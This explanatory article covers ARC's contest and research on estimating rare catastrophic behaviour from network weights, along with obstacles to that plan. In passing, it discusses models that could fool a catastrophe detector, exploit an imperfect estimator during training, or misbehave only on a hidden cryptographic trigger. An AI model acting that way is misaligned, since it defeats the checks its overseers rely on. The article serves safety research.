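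### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC launched a public contest on its problem, with a $100,000 prize pool, together with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The score combines squared error with the amount of computation used.

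The contest's networks are deeper than those on which ARC's own method did well. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. That phase ended with a final rescoring on the public leaderboard, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's review dated 18 August. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* sets networks of 1,024 neurons and 16 layers, with a deadline of 17 October 2026, so the contest has no final result yet.

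The winning score may not show whether mechanistic methods can beat sampling at this depth, because the rules allow entrants to use sampling, alone or combined with mechanistic methods. ARC gives separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. The contest measures averages and does not test rare events.

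### Can it work for a real model?

ARC directs its readers to a series of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examines obstacles to its plans. The most basic worry is that good estimates of rare behavior may be impossible. For example, a chatbot given ten random words from a dictionary has some chance of writing at least 100 words and ending with a death threat. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and it is hard to see how any analysis could add up their probabilities.

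ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows" about the probability, and need not be accurate in absolute terms. A model that plans to misbehave in some situation presumably has some idea of how often that situation arises. But nobody has said precisely what it means for a model to know such a probability. If it means having a belief that the model uses in its plans, the task is to read that belief, and it is unclear how propagating distributions through the network would help.

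The weights may also contain no information about how often real inputs trigger a failure. If a model fails only when a prompt is false, cruel and irrelevant all at once, the failure rate depends on how often people write such prompts. ARC replies that, as long as the analysis of the model stays mechanistic, it is safe to learn about the world from samples, because nobody has optimized the world to deceive the evaluator. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the evaluator can estimate the mean from data and calculate the rest. ARC says it has spent little time on this problem. Its reply also doesn't solve the three-condition example, because millions of samples would probably contain no sign of the correlation that determines the failure rate.

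ARC ultimately wants to use the estimates in training. One algorithm would search for input distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, while another adjusted the model to lower it. The search could be very hard, because it has to describe realistic situations in which the model might misbehave, without any examples of it misbehaving in them. Training against an imperfect estimate could also teach the model to exploit the estimator's mistakes, which would lower the estimate without removing the danger. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, but ARC doesn't have one. In the only training experiment that Wu and colleagues report, a network 8 neurons wide learned to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

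The search could miss a model that misbehaves only when given the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, as could ARC's proposal to test models on very wide input distributions. ARC agrees that the search would have to cover distributions that nobody can sample from.

All of this assumes a detector that recognizes catastrophes. ARC accepts that a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it. ARC's planned solution, mechanistic anomaly detection, would identify the usual reason the detector reports no problem during training, and raise an alarm if the detector later does so for a different reason. But according to the 2026 overview, nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining networks.

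A language model also runs many times with the same weights to write one answer. The closest case ARC discusses is the recurrent network, which reuses its weights at every step. ARC has no solution for random recurrent networks and expects them to be much harder than random MLPs, because the reuse allows complicated structure to arise. If an agent can search the web, its failure rate also depends on what it finds there.

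The largest trained network on which ARC has roughly matched sampling has 32 parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The language models that Angell and colleagues tested have up to 14 billion, over 400 million times as many, and larger models are in use. ARC expects trained networks to need explanations that identify which higher-order cumulants matter, and it does not yet know how to produce such explanations.

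Even the existing theorem bounds the squared error only on average over networks with random weights, so the estimate can be far too low for an unusual network. The theorem therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate of any particular model. Training selects unusual weights, and a misaligned model might be unusual in a way that makes the estimate too low.
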